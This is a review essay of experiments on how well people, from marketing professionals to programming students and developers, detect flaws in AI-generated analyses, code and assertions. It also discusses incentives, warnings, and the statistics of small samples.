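A large experiment with a bonus similar to Virk and Liu's found no benefit. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves to control the errors. Half the participants could win £0.75 on top of £1.95 if they were among the most accurate 10 percent, a bonus worth 7.5 pence on average if everyone had an equal chance of winning it.

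The bonus had no meaningful effect on accuracy, missed errors or false alarms, so neither sensitivity nor the criterion seems to have changed. Beck and colleagues suggest that the bonus may have been too small or seemed out of reach, but also that participants may already have been doing their best. The kinds of errors participants caught fit the second possibility. They corrected 82 percent of misspelled figures, such as those with confused digits, but only 31 percent of the errors they could catch only by understanding the rules for which emissions count. Being more careful should help people compare digits, but it may not help if they misunderstand the rules.

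In the same experiment, half the participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's. They objected less often than the others, missing more errors but also rejecting fewer correct figures, as one would expect if the extra work made them require stronger evidence before objecting. Virk and Liu's participants had to describe each shortcoming in writing, but had nothing more to do if they found none. This may have discouraged some of the objections that the note and bonus were meant to encourage.

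Bonuses also had a limited effect in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). Among people who rated material without AI help, a bonus for accuracy raised performance on the cases the AI had got wrong from 61.4 to 67.1 percent, but it did not raise overall accuracy. Among people who had the AI's help, the bonus did not reduce over-reliance. These results do not clearly show that bonuses increase sensitivity.

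*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants in total. In three of them, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer. The questions were about small visual details in films, chosen because the AI almost always got them wrong.

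Money made people a little more careful in the experiment that reminded them of the payments before every question. Those who could earn and lose money consulted the AI on an average of 4.5 of six questions, compared with 5.3 for the others. Their share of correct answers rose from 11 to 16 percent. They declined to answer 8 percent of the questions instead of 2 percent, but people who faced the same payments without access to the AI declined 41 percent.

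Nearly all the advice in the experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues was wrong, so participants could have given more correct answers simply by using less of it. The increase in correct answers therefore doesn't show whether they became better at recognising bad advice (sensitivity) or less willing to accept any advice (criterion).

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports the clearest improvement. Participants solved short reasoning puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. They could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly instructed to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. Of 450 people in one experiment, 238 earned $0.20 and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had been right. The other 212 received neither these rewards nor the feedback.

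When people in the comparison group consulted the chatbot, they rejected 20.0 percent of its wrong answers and 12.4 percent of its right ones. With pay and feedback, people rejected 42.3 percent of the wrong answers and 7.8 percent of the right ones. Sensitivity, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, rose from about 0.31 to 1.22, while the criterion, which measures reluctance to reject answers, fell only from about 1.00 to 0.81. People still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Wharton Executive Education (2026), part of the business school where both researchers work, presents the improvement as the more optimistic finding.

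Shaw and Nave's result doesn't carry over easily to a non-programmer with a sales forecast. Their experiment combined pay with feedback, so we can't tell which helped. Feedback may matter a great deal, because it shows people that a chatbot they trusted has just given them a wrong answer, and the sales manager gets none before she has to order. Participants could also solve many of the puzzles alone, and on puzzles without the chatbot, pay and feedback raised their accuracy from 42 to 64 percent. They could therefore check the chatbot's answers independently, and did so more when they had a reason to.

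### Accountability and a sceptical attitude

Making people answerable for their decisions can reduce their reliance on AI, but it can also make them perform worse. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), some participants learned that a member of the research team would review how they used an AI's recommendations. Everyone earned money for performance on the same terms. When participants could replace their own answer with the AI's, those in the comparison group did so 79 percent of the time. The prospect of review lowered this rate by about 7 percentage points and reduced performance, because people passed up accurate recommendations.

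This looks like a shift in the criterion that made people worse off. But the researchers made participants answerable for using AI, not for being wrong. A manager who has to justify a bad forecast to her director has a reason to check what the AI tells her, while one who fears looking lazy for using AI has a reason to ignore it even when it is right.

Professional programmers often describe scepticism as a virtue in itself. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) analysed a sample of 3,100 blog articles and online discussions about code review, in which programmers check changes before adding them to a project. From these, they proposed that sceptical reviewers read AI-written code more closely, work more slowly and catch more mistakes, and that reviewers read more carefully when their team holds people responsible for the code.

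Both propositions are reasonable, but they reflect opinion. Agarwal and colleagues did not measure how many mistakes sceptical reviewers caught, and they describe their theory as proposed, not validated. A programmer who becomes suspicious can also trace what each line does, which a non-programmer can't.

Beck and colleagues measured scepticism by asking 1,230 of their participants about their attitudes to AI and automation a week or more before the checking task. Those with less favourable attitudes caught more errors and rejected more correct figures, and they were more accurate overall. However, the test favoured people who objected often. Four of the seven figures that counted were wrong, so someone who rejected everything would have scored 57 percent and someone who accepted everything 43 percent. At least part of the sceptics' advantage could therefore come from a greater readiness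 to reject figures rather than better judgement. They may also have differed from the others in ways unrelated to AI.

### Trust, effort or ability?

Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest why incentives work in some experiments but not others. They treat over-reliance as a choice in which people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they stand to gain, and accept the answer when checking doesn't seem worthwhile. They tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find the exit of a maze with an AI's help.

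Explanations from the AI reduced over-reliance in harder mazes but not in easy ones, because in harder mazes following the explanation took much less effort than solving the maze. Making the explanations easier to understand reduced over-reliance further. In the experiment on pay, with 114 people, over-reliance fell as the reward for a correct answer rose. Over-reliance can fall because people get better at telling right answers from wrong (sensitivity) or because they become less willing to accept any answer (the criterion). But anyone who traces a path through a maze can see whether it leads to the exit, so more checking should have improved sensitivity.

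A simplified version of the argument shows what warnings and bonuses can be expected to do:

value of checking = chance of a flaw × chance of finding it × gain from finding it − cost of checking

Suppose the sales manager thinks there is a 30 percent chance that her forecast is flawed. If it is, an hour of checking would give her a 10 percent chance of finding the flaw, which would save $2,000. The check is therefore worth 0.3 × 0.1 × $2,000 = $60, minus the cost of her hour. A warning that doubles her suspicion would raise the $60 to $120, as would doubling the savings. If she has no chance of finding the flaw, the check is worth nothing, no matter how suspicious she is or how much she could save.

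This fits the mixed results reasonably well. Incentives helped most with mazes and short puzzles, where participants had some way to find the answer themselves. They had no measurable effect on Beck and colleagues' participants, who often misunderstood the rules they were applying. The experiments also differed in how much they paid and whether they gave feedback, so ability is only one possible reason for the difference.

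It also complicates the inference from Virk and Liu's surveys. A participant who doubts that she can find anything wrong with a statistical method may sensibly stop looking, and her low effort is then partly a result of low ability. Virk and Liu thought some participants lacked the interest to engage deeply with the methods. But in the second survey, the time participants spent on a task did not explain why some recognised better alternatives to the AI's choices and others didn't.

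These measures make it unlikely that participants missed flaws because it hadn't occurred to them that the AI could be wrong. They don't show that participants tried as hard as they could, or that a larger reward wouldn't have led them to find more flaws. Virk and Liu describe the participants in their first survey as "sceptical and motivated", which fairly describes what the researchers intended, but they did not measure either quality.

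A stronger test would mix sound analyses with flawed ones and ask participants beforehand how many flaws they expected. Researchers would pay participants for each correct verdict, penalise missed flaws and rejections of sound work equally, and randomly assign who was warned and how much each correct verdict paid. The test would also need many more people. Even if a warning raised the share who noticed a particular flaw from 50 to 80 percent, a very large effect, researchers would need about 39 people in each group, warned and unwarned, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

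## How many flaws did sceptical business professionals find?

The ten people in Virk and Liu's first survey, who had received both the warning and the chance of a bonus, found many flaws between them, including technical flaws that one might expect non-programmers to miss. But they found no flaw consistently. Many of the flaws were each noticed by only one person, and some of the serious ones were noticed by nobody.

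### Ten participants and eight analyses

Virk and Liu recruited the participants through Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies. They selected people who worked in marketing or sales and did not program. Such a group can include both a brand manager who reads sales models every month and a salesperson who has never seen one.

All eight tasks used 27 weeks of marketing data for a hypothetical TV company. Participants could know that electronics sell well before Christmas, but they had no background knowledge of this company, such as whether it had run out of stock in October. Virk and Liu acknowledge that people might detect more errors in their usual work or in their own branch of marketing.

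Llama-3.1-70B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, wrote the plain-language explanations of the code. Virk and Liu then corrected them, so participants read accurate accounts of what the program had done. Nobody makes such corrections in everyday use, so in this respect the survey was easier than real work.

Virk and Liu labelled each flaw by its consequences and by the knowledge needed to recognise it. A "safety-critical" flaw could harm a business by leading to a bad decision, though engineers usually reserve the term for failures that can injure people. Recognising a "technical" flaw takes knowledge of statistics or programming, and recognising a "domain" flaw takes knowledge of marketing. A careful reader can recognise a "neither" flaw without special knowledge. Any of these three kinds of flaw can also be safety-critical.

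### Three flaws

In one task, the user asked about a range of prices but the AI tested only one, and five of the ten participants noticed. Suppose a manager asks how sales would respond to prices between $400 and $600, and the AI reports the expected sales at $500. That answer may be correct, but the manager still can't see whether a lower price would bring in more money. Noticing the problem doesn't require statistics or marketing experience, only comparing the request with the answer.

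Such comparisons are easier to overlook than they sound. In one example in LatentView's guide to sales models, the stated aim is to raise television advertising by 20 percent and discounts by 10 percent. The procedure on the same page swaps the two percentages, but the results use the original ones. Spotting the swap requires no statistics, yet whoever checked the guide before publication missed it.

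Another task was to find the combination of inputs, such as advertising and discounts, that gives the highest predicted sales (optimisation). The AI limited the search to values within the company's historical ranges, and none of the ten participants questioned this.

They may have had good reason not to. In a linear regression, each extra point of discount adds the same amount to predicted sales, so a search with no limit on the discount would recommend giving the product away. Past values are a natural limit because there is no evidence about any others. LatentView also bases its weekly maximum for discounts on historic values, but it limits television advertising to the point at which more advertising stops adding much to sales.

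The historical limit does harm when the best choice lies outside the company's experience. If the company has never spent more than $50,000 a week on advertising and the best amount would be $80,000, the analysis will recommend $50,000 at most. A manager who doesn't know about the limit will think this is the best possible budget. The AI should at least have pointed out the limit. But participants who didn't mention it may have missed it, or may have read about it and thought it sensible, so the fact that none of the ten participants reported this flaw is weak evidence that they missed it.

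In the first task, the AI left out relevant features, the input variables that an analysis uses, and no participant named them. For a sales model, LatentView's guide lists candidates including competitors' actions, product launches and the number of shops that stock the product. It also covers "adstock", the effect that an advertisement still has after people have seen it. Most marketing professionals would probably recognise these items at once, but recalling them unprompted while reading about a statistical procedure is harder.

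### A discrepancy in the totals

Virk and Liu report 79 flaws in total. They classify 72.2 percent as having technical content, and give shares of 33.3 and 40.7 percent for two other labels. The shares add up to more than 100 percent because the labels overlap. However, 33.3 and 40.7 percent can't be shares of 79 flaws. The nearest possible shares are 32.9 and 34.2 percent (26 and 27 flaws) for the first, and 40.5 and 41.8 percent (32 and 33 flaws) for the second.

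The three shares correspond to 39, 18 and 22 flaws out of 54, and no other total below 100 fits all three. Participants may have made 79 valid observations about 54 distinct flaws, or about 1.5 per flaw, which would agree with the finding that many flaws were noticed by only one person. This is a guess, and the discrepancy could also be a mistake. Ten people each reviewed eight analyses, making 80 reviews, so if 79 is the number of observations, participants made about one valid criticism per review.

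The largest share is the same under either total, because 57 of 79 is also 72.2 percent. So most of the flaws that these non-programmers identified involved technical content, which shows that some people without training can criticise a technical method.

The share of detected flaws that were technical depends partly on how many flaws of each type there were to find, so it doesn't show that the professionals were better at finding technical flaws than other flaws. For example, if a set of analyses has 80 technical flaws and 20 others, and readers find 18 of the technical flaws and 7 of the others, then 72 percent of the flaws they find are technical. But they have found only 22.5 percent of the technical flaws, compared with 35 percent of the others. To compare the types, a researcher needs a detection rate for each.

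### What participants noticed and what they passed over

Participants often approved of the AI's methods in broad terms, which isn't necessarily wrong. Regression, for instance, is a standard method for this kind of data, and a data scientist might approve of it too. But a generally suitable method can still give a bad answer if the AI applies it badly, for example by testing only one price. Someone who checks only whether the method is reasonable will miss this kind of flaw.

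They also left much of their knowledge of marketing unused. People in other professions sometimes do the same when an AI's reasoning is hard to follow. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (Hugie, Hatscher and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Lebovitz and colleagues of radiologists in three hospital departments who received unexplained AI recommendations. Radiologists in one department investigated the recommendations and related them to their own reading of the images. Those in the other two did not, and made their final decisions without the AI's input. They all knew how to read a scan, but connecting that knowledge to the AI's output took considerable effort, and they were already busy.

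Many of Virk and Liu's participants wanted graphs and concrete results instead of descriptions of statistical methods. Experts also check AI-run analyses visually. Hugie and colleagues observed ten biologists who used an AI system called Claude Science to analyse their own tissue images, and all ten inspected images to assess the AI's work. Across the ten sessions the AI produced 75 visualisations, none interactive, and four of the biologists opened their data or results in a separate image viewer to see what they needed.

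Biologists can overlay a program's cell boundaries on the original image to see whether the lines follow the cells. A marketer might similarly check a chart of weekly sales. If the highest bars fall in the last week of November and the weeks before Christmas, the chart brings the holidays to mind in a way that a sentence about regression coefficients does not. The participants' request is therefore reasonable, though neither study measured whether pictures help people find more flaws. Hugie and colleagues, who recorded how scientists checked their results, note that a checked result isn't necessarily correct.

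A chart would help less with the limit on the optimisation, which concerns values the company never tried, so no chart of its past could show them. In general, participants noticed explicit errors, which give the reader a specific sentence or number to object to, more often than omissions.

Some of the participants' criticisms were invalid. A manager who objects to a sound step may get the AI to replace it with a worse one. Invalid criticisms also complicate the scoring, because a simple tally of rejected analyses would count it as a success when a participant rejected a flawed analysis for a mistaken reason.

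It is also not always clear whether a criticism is valid. A participant could have objected to any of the eight analyses because 27 weeks of data include at most one Christmas, which makes it impossible to separate the usual effect of Christmas from whatever else happened at the time. This is a serious limitation of the data, but researchers might disagree about whether it counts as a flaw in the AI's approach.

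### What the numbers allow

If five of ten people shown a flaw identify it, the best single estimate of the detection rate is 50 percent, but the rate among all similar people could be quite different. Statisticians express this uncertainty with a 95 percent confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would include the true rate in about 95 of every 100 repeated studies.

The usual textbook formula for a 95 percent confidence interval works badly for small groups. It takes the observed share p̂ and adds and subtracts 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where n is the number of people. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated that with ten people and a true rate of 50 percent, the interval contains the true rate 89 percent of the time instead of 95. If nobody notices a flaw, p̂ is 0 and the formula gives an interval from 0 to 0, which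 wrongly implies that the true rate is known to be zero.

For groups of 40 or fewer, Brown and colleagues recommend either of two alternatives. The simpler one to calculate is the Wilson interval:

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The Wilson interval contains every true rate for which the observed share would not be too surprising. For five out of ten, it is (0.692 ± 0.365)/1.384, or about 24 to 76 percent. The table also shows the Clopper–Pearson interval, which is more cautious and usually wider.

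| Participants who noticed the flaw | Wilson interval | Clopper–Pearson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0–28% | 0–31% |
| 1 of 10 | 2–40% | 0.3–45% |
| 5 of 10 | 24–76% | 19–81% |

So the flaw that half the participants noticed could be noticed by a quarter of similar professionals, or by three quarters. A flaw that no participant noticed could still be noticed by up to 31 percent of them. If 31 percent would notice a flaw, the probability that all ten participants miss it is 0.69^10, or about 2.5 percent, which is the most that the method allows for chance in one direction.

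These intervals account only for random sampling error. They are valid only if the participants are a random sample of some larger group, and people who sign up for paid surveys are not a random sample of marketing and sales professionals.

Nobody noticed some of the flaws, and only one person noticed many of the others. The flaws may have differed greatly in difficulty, but chance would produce the same pattern even if they were all equally hard to notice. Suppose there are 20 flaws, and each person has a 10 percent chance of noticing each one. On average, ten people will all miss about 7 of the flaws, only one person will notice each of another 8, and two or more people will notice each of the remaining 5.

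Even the contrast between the single tested price (noticed by five of ten) and the missing features (noticed by none of ten) is uncertain. The same ten people saw both flaws, and five noticed only the first while nobody noticed only the second. If the two flaws were equally noticeable, all five would have noticed the same one about one time in 16. A reader who looks for the most striking contrast among many flaws should expect to find some like this by chance.

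The 80 reviews don't make up for the small number of people, because a person who reads closely in one task probably does so in the next. If ρ is the correlation between one person's results on different tasks, the reviews carry roughly as much information about the average detection rate as

80 / (1 + 7ρ)

independent reviews. With no correlation that is 80, and with perfect correlation it is 10. A moderate correlation of 0.3 would give about 26.

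Even with larger numbers, nobody could have calculated sensitivity (d′), because none of the analyses was sound, so there is no false alarm rate. Researchers could partly solve this by dividing each analysis into steps and counting objections to the sound ones. If the eight analyses had 40 steps, 10 of them flawed, and a participant objected to 3 flawed steps and 3 sound ones, the hit rate would be 30 percent and the false alarm rate 10 percent, giving a d′ of about 0.76. But a flaw such as a missing holiday doesn't belong to any step, so this method would leave out the flaws that participants found hardest to detect.

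### Would specialists have found more?

No group of data scientists did the same eight tasks, so the survey can't show how much of the difficulty came from being a non-programmer. Trained people also miss many faults when they check complicated work.

*A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes an experiment with 607 reviewers for a medical journal, whose job was to find weaknesses in research in their own field. Researchers added nine major errors to each of three reports of medical trials, and the reviewers found an average of 2.6. *Keep calm and carry on*, which describes the same experiment, reports that between 418 and 522 reviewers examined each paper and found an average of 2.58 to about 3 of the nine errors.

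Different specialists also often find different faults. Usability evaluators look for problems that people have using a product, such as a confusing menu. In *The evaluator effect in usability studies*, Jacobsen, Hertzum and John had four evaluators analyse the same four videotaped sessions. The evaluators found 93 problems between them. Only 20 percent were found by all four, and 46 percent were each found by only one. *The evaluator effect*, a review of eleven studies, found that average agreement between any two evaluators ranged from 5 to 65 percent. Both novices and experienced evaluators disagreed in this way.

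The scattered finds in Virk and Liu's survey are therefore not unique to non-programmers, and they don't by themselves show a lack of ability. But they matter for anyone who works alone. If each person has a 10 percent chance of noticing a flaw, there is about a 65 percent chance that at least one person in a group of ten will notice it. The sales manager looking at a forecast by herself has only a 10 percent chance. A total for the whole group therefore makes the participants look more capable than any one of them would be at work.

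### Can overconfidence be ruled out?

Virk and Liu conclude that overconfidence can't explain the missed flaws, which is plausible if overconfidence means blind trust. Participants who thought the AI was always right would have had little reason to write criticisms, but these participants wrote many, some of them invalid.

But people can accept that an AI often errs and still be too confident about the analysis in front of them. The warning gave no error rate, and all eight analyses were flawed. A participant who took "often" to mean one analysis in three would have expected about five of the eight to be sound, and might well have concluded that an analysis was one of those five if its explanation seemed reasonable.

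People can also overestimate their ability to find mistakes. A participant who reads an explanation once and finds nothing may think that one reading was enough. *Is this real?*, which covers research on faked images and videos, describes experiments in which people tried to tell computer-generated faces from real ones. In some, people did no better than chance. In others, they were right 60 to 65 percent of the time but overestimated how well they could do it, even though they knew they were looking for fakes.

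Research on fake videos also supports Virk and Liu's view that suspicion isn't enough. *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* concludes that warning labels don't enable people to spot the irregularities themselves. If people can't find visible faults in a video after a warning, they may well struggle to find flaws in a statistical method. The comparison is loose, though, because a video contains no plain-language account of how it was made.

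Virk and Liu could have separated these explanations by asking participants, after each analysis, how likely it was to contain a serious flaw. If a participant missed a flaw, an answer of "90 percent" would mean they were suspicious but couldn't find the problem, while "20 percent" would mean they were still overconfident despite the note at the top of the page. The written criticisms show that participants did not trust the AI blindly, but they can't show how many flaws were missed by each kind of participant.

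## How well do beginners and programmers do?

Virk and Liu's marketing and sales professionals read explanations of the code because they could not have understood the code itself. Someone who has taken a programming course can read both, so they have at least a chance of finding implementation flaws. But in studies that compared performance on faulty and sound work, both beginners and programmers did markedly worse on the faulty work.

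### Students after one course

Zi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *I Would Have Written My Code Differently*, tested 32 students at Northeastern University who had completed only one computing course, an introduction to the language Python. Each student did five tasks, for a total of 160. Each task gave a short description of what a function should do, along with a function that Meta's model Code Llama had written for that purpose. (A function is a piece of a program that takes an input and returns an output.) The code was faulty in half of the tasks.

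The student first read the description and predicted what the function should return for three inputs. Next, the student read the code and predicted what it would return for the same inputs, shown in a different order. Finally, the student saw the right answers and wrote about what had happened. Zi and colleagues reminded the students that the code might have bugs and that the point of the study was to find them.

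One function was supposed to reverse each word in a list and then sort the list. Given "cat" and "dog", it should return "god", "tac". One faulty version reverses the words again after sorting, so it returns "dog", "cat". A student who answers "god", "tac" for both versions has understood the description but missed the extra step. Some inputs wouldn't expose the mistake. For example, "mom" and "dad" read the same backwards, so both versions return "dad", "mom".

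Students predicted all three outputs correctly from the description in 95 tasks (59.3 percent), but from the code in only 52 (32.5 percent). Even when they predicted correctly from the description, they did so from the code only 42 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent when they got the description wrong.

Students did significantly worse on faulty code than on sound code. This is partly due to the procedure. A student who understands the description can repeat the same answers for sound code and be right without reading it, but repeating them for faulty code leads to a mistake. The scores on sound code may therefore overstate how well students understood it.

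Many students seem to have repeated their answers. Twenty-nine of the 32 gave the same output for the code as for the description at least once when the code returned something else. Only three said they had assumed the code would work as described. Zi and colleagues suspect automation bias, a tendency to trust an automated system over one's own judgement.

The figure of 29 is less damning than it sounds, because each student made 15 predictions about code. If each prediction had an independent 15 percent chance of going wrong in this way, about 29 of 32 students would do it at least once. Repeating an answer also doesn't always show trust in the code. Eighteen students said they had met Python features they didn't know, such as "[::-1]", which reverses a word. A student who can't work out what a line does may give the intended output as a best guess, even if they suspect the code is wrong.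 The count could also include students who misread a description and then repeated their wrong answer for correct code.

Half of the students (16) reported seeing code that they thought was wrong even though they couldn't predict its output. Ten of them could point to exactly where the code departed from the description. The other six could tell there was a bug but couldn't relate it to what the code was meant to do. These reports are more direct evidence of detection than the predictions are, but the students wrote many of them after seeing the right answers, so hindsight may have helped.

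Students sometimes suspected the wrong thing. One noticed a function that called itself, a standard technique known as recursion. The student thought this was wrong because they would have written the code differently, and answered that it would fail for every input. Another student noticed that an output didn't match the description and blamed the example.

Asking students to predict outputs measures how well they understand the code, and only indirectly whether they detect flaws. A student may spot the second reversal but make a mistake when applying it to three lists of words, and fail. Another may trace every step correctly and pass without comparing the result with the description or noticing the flaw. The true detection rate could therefore be higher or lower than 32.5 percent.

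The problems and descriptions came from an earlier experiment, *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other* (Nguyen, Babe and colleagues, 2024), in which 120 students who had taken one programming course asked an AI for code. The researchers deliberately had software test the code so that the students didn't have to detect errors themselves. Beginners were likely to accept wrong code and move on, and the researchers wanted to see how they would correct their requests. Even when the students knew which code was wrong, they eventually solved only 57 percent of the problems on average, according to Zi and colleagues.

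### Programmers checking assertions

Working programmers should find this kind of task easier because they routinely read unfamiliar code. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested 86 people who could read Python, two thirds of them professional developers. They judged assertions, which are conditions that a program's result must meet. If it doesn't, the program stops with an error. Some researchers have proposed that people review an AI's assertions instead of its code, since an assertion is much shorter. This would work only if people could tell correct assertions from incorrect ones.

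Each participant saw ten short functions, each with a description and an assertion that an older OpenAI model had written. They had to assume the function was correct and decide whether the assertion described it accurately. About half of the assertions were incorrect, meaning they would reject at least one correct result. Kaufman and Murali don't mention warning participants about incorrect assertions, but the task was to look for them.

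One function, "common", returns the values that two lists share, sorted and without repeats. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], it should return [1]. An incorrect assertion computes the expected result by keeping each value in the first list that is also in the second list and appears exactly once in the function's result. Only the two 1s meet both conditions, so the expected result is [1, 1] and the assertion fails when the function returns the right answer.

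This mistake is easy to overlook. The condition "exactly once" counts repeats in the wrong list, though it looks as if it deals with them. The assertion passes on both examples in the function's description because neither has a repeated value in its first list. Only 10 percent of the programmers who saw this assertion recognised that it was incorrect, whereas 92 percent of those who saw a correct assertion for the same function recognised that it was correct.

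This was the largest such gap for any function. Overall, participants correctly judged 73.9 percent of the correct assertions and 49.0 percent of the incorrect ones. Their confidence averaged about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5 for both kinds, and was no higher when they were right than when they were wrong.

The programmers judged 49.0 percent of the incorrect assertions to be incorrect (the hit rate) and 26.1 percent of the correct ones (the false alarm rate). These pooled rates give a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.62 and a criterion (c) of about 0.33, neither of which Kaufman and Murali report. The programmers could tell correct and incorrect assertions apart to some extent, and they were somewhat reluctant to call an assertion incorrect.

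A sensitivity of 0.62 is not much use in practice. Suppose 30 of 100 assertions are incorrect and a programmer with these rates reviews them all. The programmer accepts about 67, of which 15 are incorrect. An accepted assertion therefore has a 77 percent chance of being correct, up from 70 percent before the review.

The pooled rates also conceal large differences between functions. The pattern was reversed for "match_parens", where 82 percent of programmers recognised the incorrect assertion but only 18 percent recognised the correct one. They therefore objected to each version 82 percent of the time, which gives a sensitivity of about zero. For "common", they objected to 10 percent of the incorrect versions and 8 percent of the correct ones, so they could hardly tell those apart either. For "any_int", they objected to 75 percent of the incorrect versions and 18 percent of the correct ones,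 a sensitivity of about 1.6.

These per-function figures are rough, since each version received only about 14 judgements on average, and Kaufman and Murali chose these functions for their unusual results. But they suggest a programmer's ability to detect a flaw depends heavily on the flaw, so the average of 0.62 may not describe most assertions well.

### What comments added

Four fifths of the assertions came with a comment, a plain-language note on what the assertion checks. Kaufman and Murali varied how well the comment matched the assertion. An exact comment meant the same as the assertion. An over-specified comment added a requirement that wasn't in the assertion, an under-specified comment left one out, and an incorrect comment did both. For example, the under-specified comment for the correct assertion about "common" included the requirements that the values came from both lists and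 were sorted, but not that each appeared only once.

Kaufman and Murali preregistered a prediction that comments would help, depending on their quality. They found no significant improvement, even with exact comments. Under-specified comments seem to have done some harm. Participants who saw them were right 54.3 percent of the time, compared with 62.7 percent for those who saw none, although Kaufman and Murali present this difference only as anecdotal. Accuracy was significantly lower with under-specified comments than with exact ones (p = 0.037), but the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons, so this result is fragile.

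The effect on confidence is better supported (p = 0.005). Confidence averaged 4.25 out of 5 with under-specified comments and 3.99 with no comments, so an incomplete explanation made people more confident without making them more accurate.

Even exact comments didn't make participants more accurate, though participants spent longer when they had one (about 115 seconds, compared with 94 without). An exact comment on an incorrect assertion accurately describes a wrong requirement, so the reader still has to compare that requirement with what the function should do.

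Virk and Liu's participants, whose explanations the researchers had corrected, were in a similar position. When an explanation leaves something out, a programmer who suspects an omission can compare the comment with the assertion, while a non-programmer can rely only on the explanation.

### How programmers reached their verdicts

To find out why some assertions were so hard, Kaufman and Murali asked ten more people, seven of them professional programmers, to think aloud while judging five assertions each. All the assertions had exact comments. The participants got 11 of the 50 judgments wrong, a lower error rate than in the main experiment, although three of the five functions were those with the most lopsided results. Explaining their reasoning to a researcher may have made them more careful.

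Participants often compared the assertion with the description one requirement at a time. This worked well for "any_int", whose description requires whole numbers, because participants could see that the incorrect assertion left that requirement out. Virk and Liu's participants tended to overlook omissions, but they had no list of requirements to compare against, because nobody had written down that an analysis of sales peaks should cover holidays. The same comparison fails on "common", where the incorrect assertion seems to address every requirement but gets one wrong.

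Others followed the logic step by step or tried specific inputs. An input that makes the assertion reject a right answer proves that the assertion is incorrect, as [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4] do for "common". Participants used such counterexamples in 18 of the 29 cases in which they judged an assertion to be incorrect, but in 14 of those 18 they already had doubts and used the counterexample to confirm them. People may therefore never test a flawed assertion this way if it doesn't look suspicious to them.

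In the main experiment, programmers who caught an incorrect assertion spent an average of 123 seconds on it, while those who accepted it spent 97. Some of the extra time probably went into confirming a flaw the programmer already suspected, so the difference may not mean that spending more time leads to more detection.

People were wrong in seven of the 12 cases where they relied at least partly on intuition, compared with four of the other 38. Intuition didn't necessarily cause the mistakes, since people may have fallen back on it when an assertion was too hard to work through.

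Kaufman and Murali found no evidence that general programming experience, skill in Python, practice with assertions or use of AI predicted accuracy. *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025) suggests that experience does matter. In its experiment, programmers repaired faulty programs, some with help from GPT-4o mini, and a proof tool checked whether each repair was correct. Expert programmers could often sense that an answer was made up and ignore it, whereas novices were at serious risk of failure.

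That experiment was small, so the disagreement may be due to chance. The tasks also differed. An expert who has repaired hundreds of programs may well recognise a bad repair, but few programmers have judged hundreds of assertions. Only one of the ten people who thought aloud reported a lot of experience with assertions. Most participants in the main experiment had between one and ten years of programming experience, so that experiment could not have shown how much better they were than complete beginners.

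### Bugs planted in a programming course

Students might learn to find flaws through practice, but AI systems now solve most introductory exercises correctly, which gives students little reason to read the code closely. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by planting bugs in the code. They analysed 2,636 sessions from 917 students in an introductory course at the University of Auckland, where a session was one student's attempt at one problem. Students described a program in ordinary language, and GPT-4o mini wrote it in C. The instructions warned students that the model was likely to make mistakes and told them to read the code carefully.

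The course software ran every program against hidden tests before the student saw it. If the program failed, the student received it unchanged, and Pădurean and colleagues call its flaw a natural bug. If it passed, the software had the model insert a small mistake and checked that the altered program still ran but failed a test. In an exercise on counting the negative numbers in a list, for example, the altered program might add two instead of one for each negative number. The students weren't told which kind of bug they had.

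When the first program a student received had a planted bug, the student's next step succeeded 90 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for a natural bug. Students who edited the code typically changed four characters after a planted bug and 24 after a natural one. A planted bug is by design one small mistake in a program that otherwise works, while a natural bug often means that the request was unclear or incomplete, so the difference doesn't show that students are better at finding planted bugs in general.

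*Understanding Student Perceptions Mistakes and Debugging Approaches* (2026) covers more than 900 students doing similar exercises. Their most common mistake was leaving key details out of the request. When a request failed, they focused more on clarifying what they wanted than on tracing the code or examining the tests. That may be sensible when the request is at fault, but it gives them little practice in reading code.

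The 90 percent also includes successes in which the student repaired nothing. After a planted bug, 31 percent of students sent the AI a new request instead of editing the code. Pădurean and colleagues counted this as a success if the AI's next program would have passed the tests without the new bug that the software planted in it. The AI had just solved the same problem, so it would often solve it again whether or not the student had found the bug. Of the 68 percent who edited the code, 92 percent got the program working before they turned to the AI again, which is a better indication of students' ability to repair code.

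The students had to repair bugs but not detect them, because the tests had already shown that the program was wrong and where its output failed. They only had to find the cause. In about 7 percent of responses, the software failed to plant a bug and the students received sound code. The tests showed that this code passed, so the students never had to decide for themselves whether a program was sound.

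The results also can't show that the students got better, because the study had no comparison group and didn't test the students before and after the exercise. Pădurean and colleagues say that the learning benefits remain to be tested. About half of the students agreed that the bugs were easy to locate and fix, and many wrote that the exercise had given them useful practice in debugging and understanding code. That practice may have taught them to locate bugs, but every search began with a failed test, so they may not have learned to suspect a bug without one.

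### Comparing the results

Other studies record only what students think of the AI's work. In *Beyond Correctness* (2026), first-year software engineering students at the University of Sydney kept a journal rating the AI outputs they received. They classed only five interactions as containing major hallucination errors. Their ratings can't show whether the AI rarely made serious errors or the students missed them.

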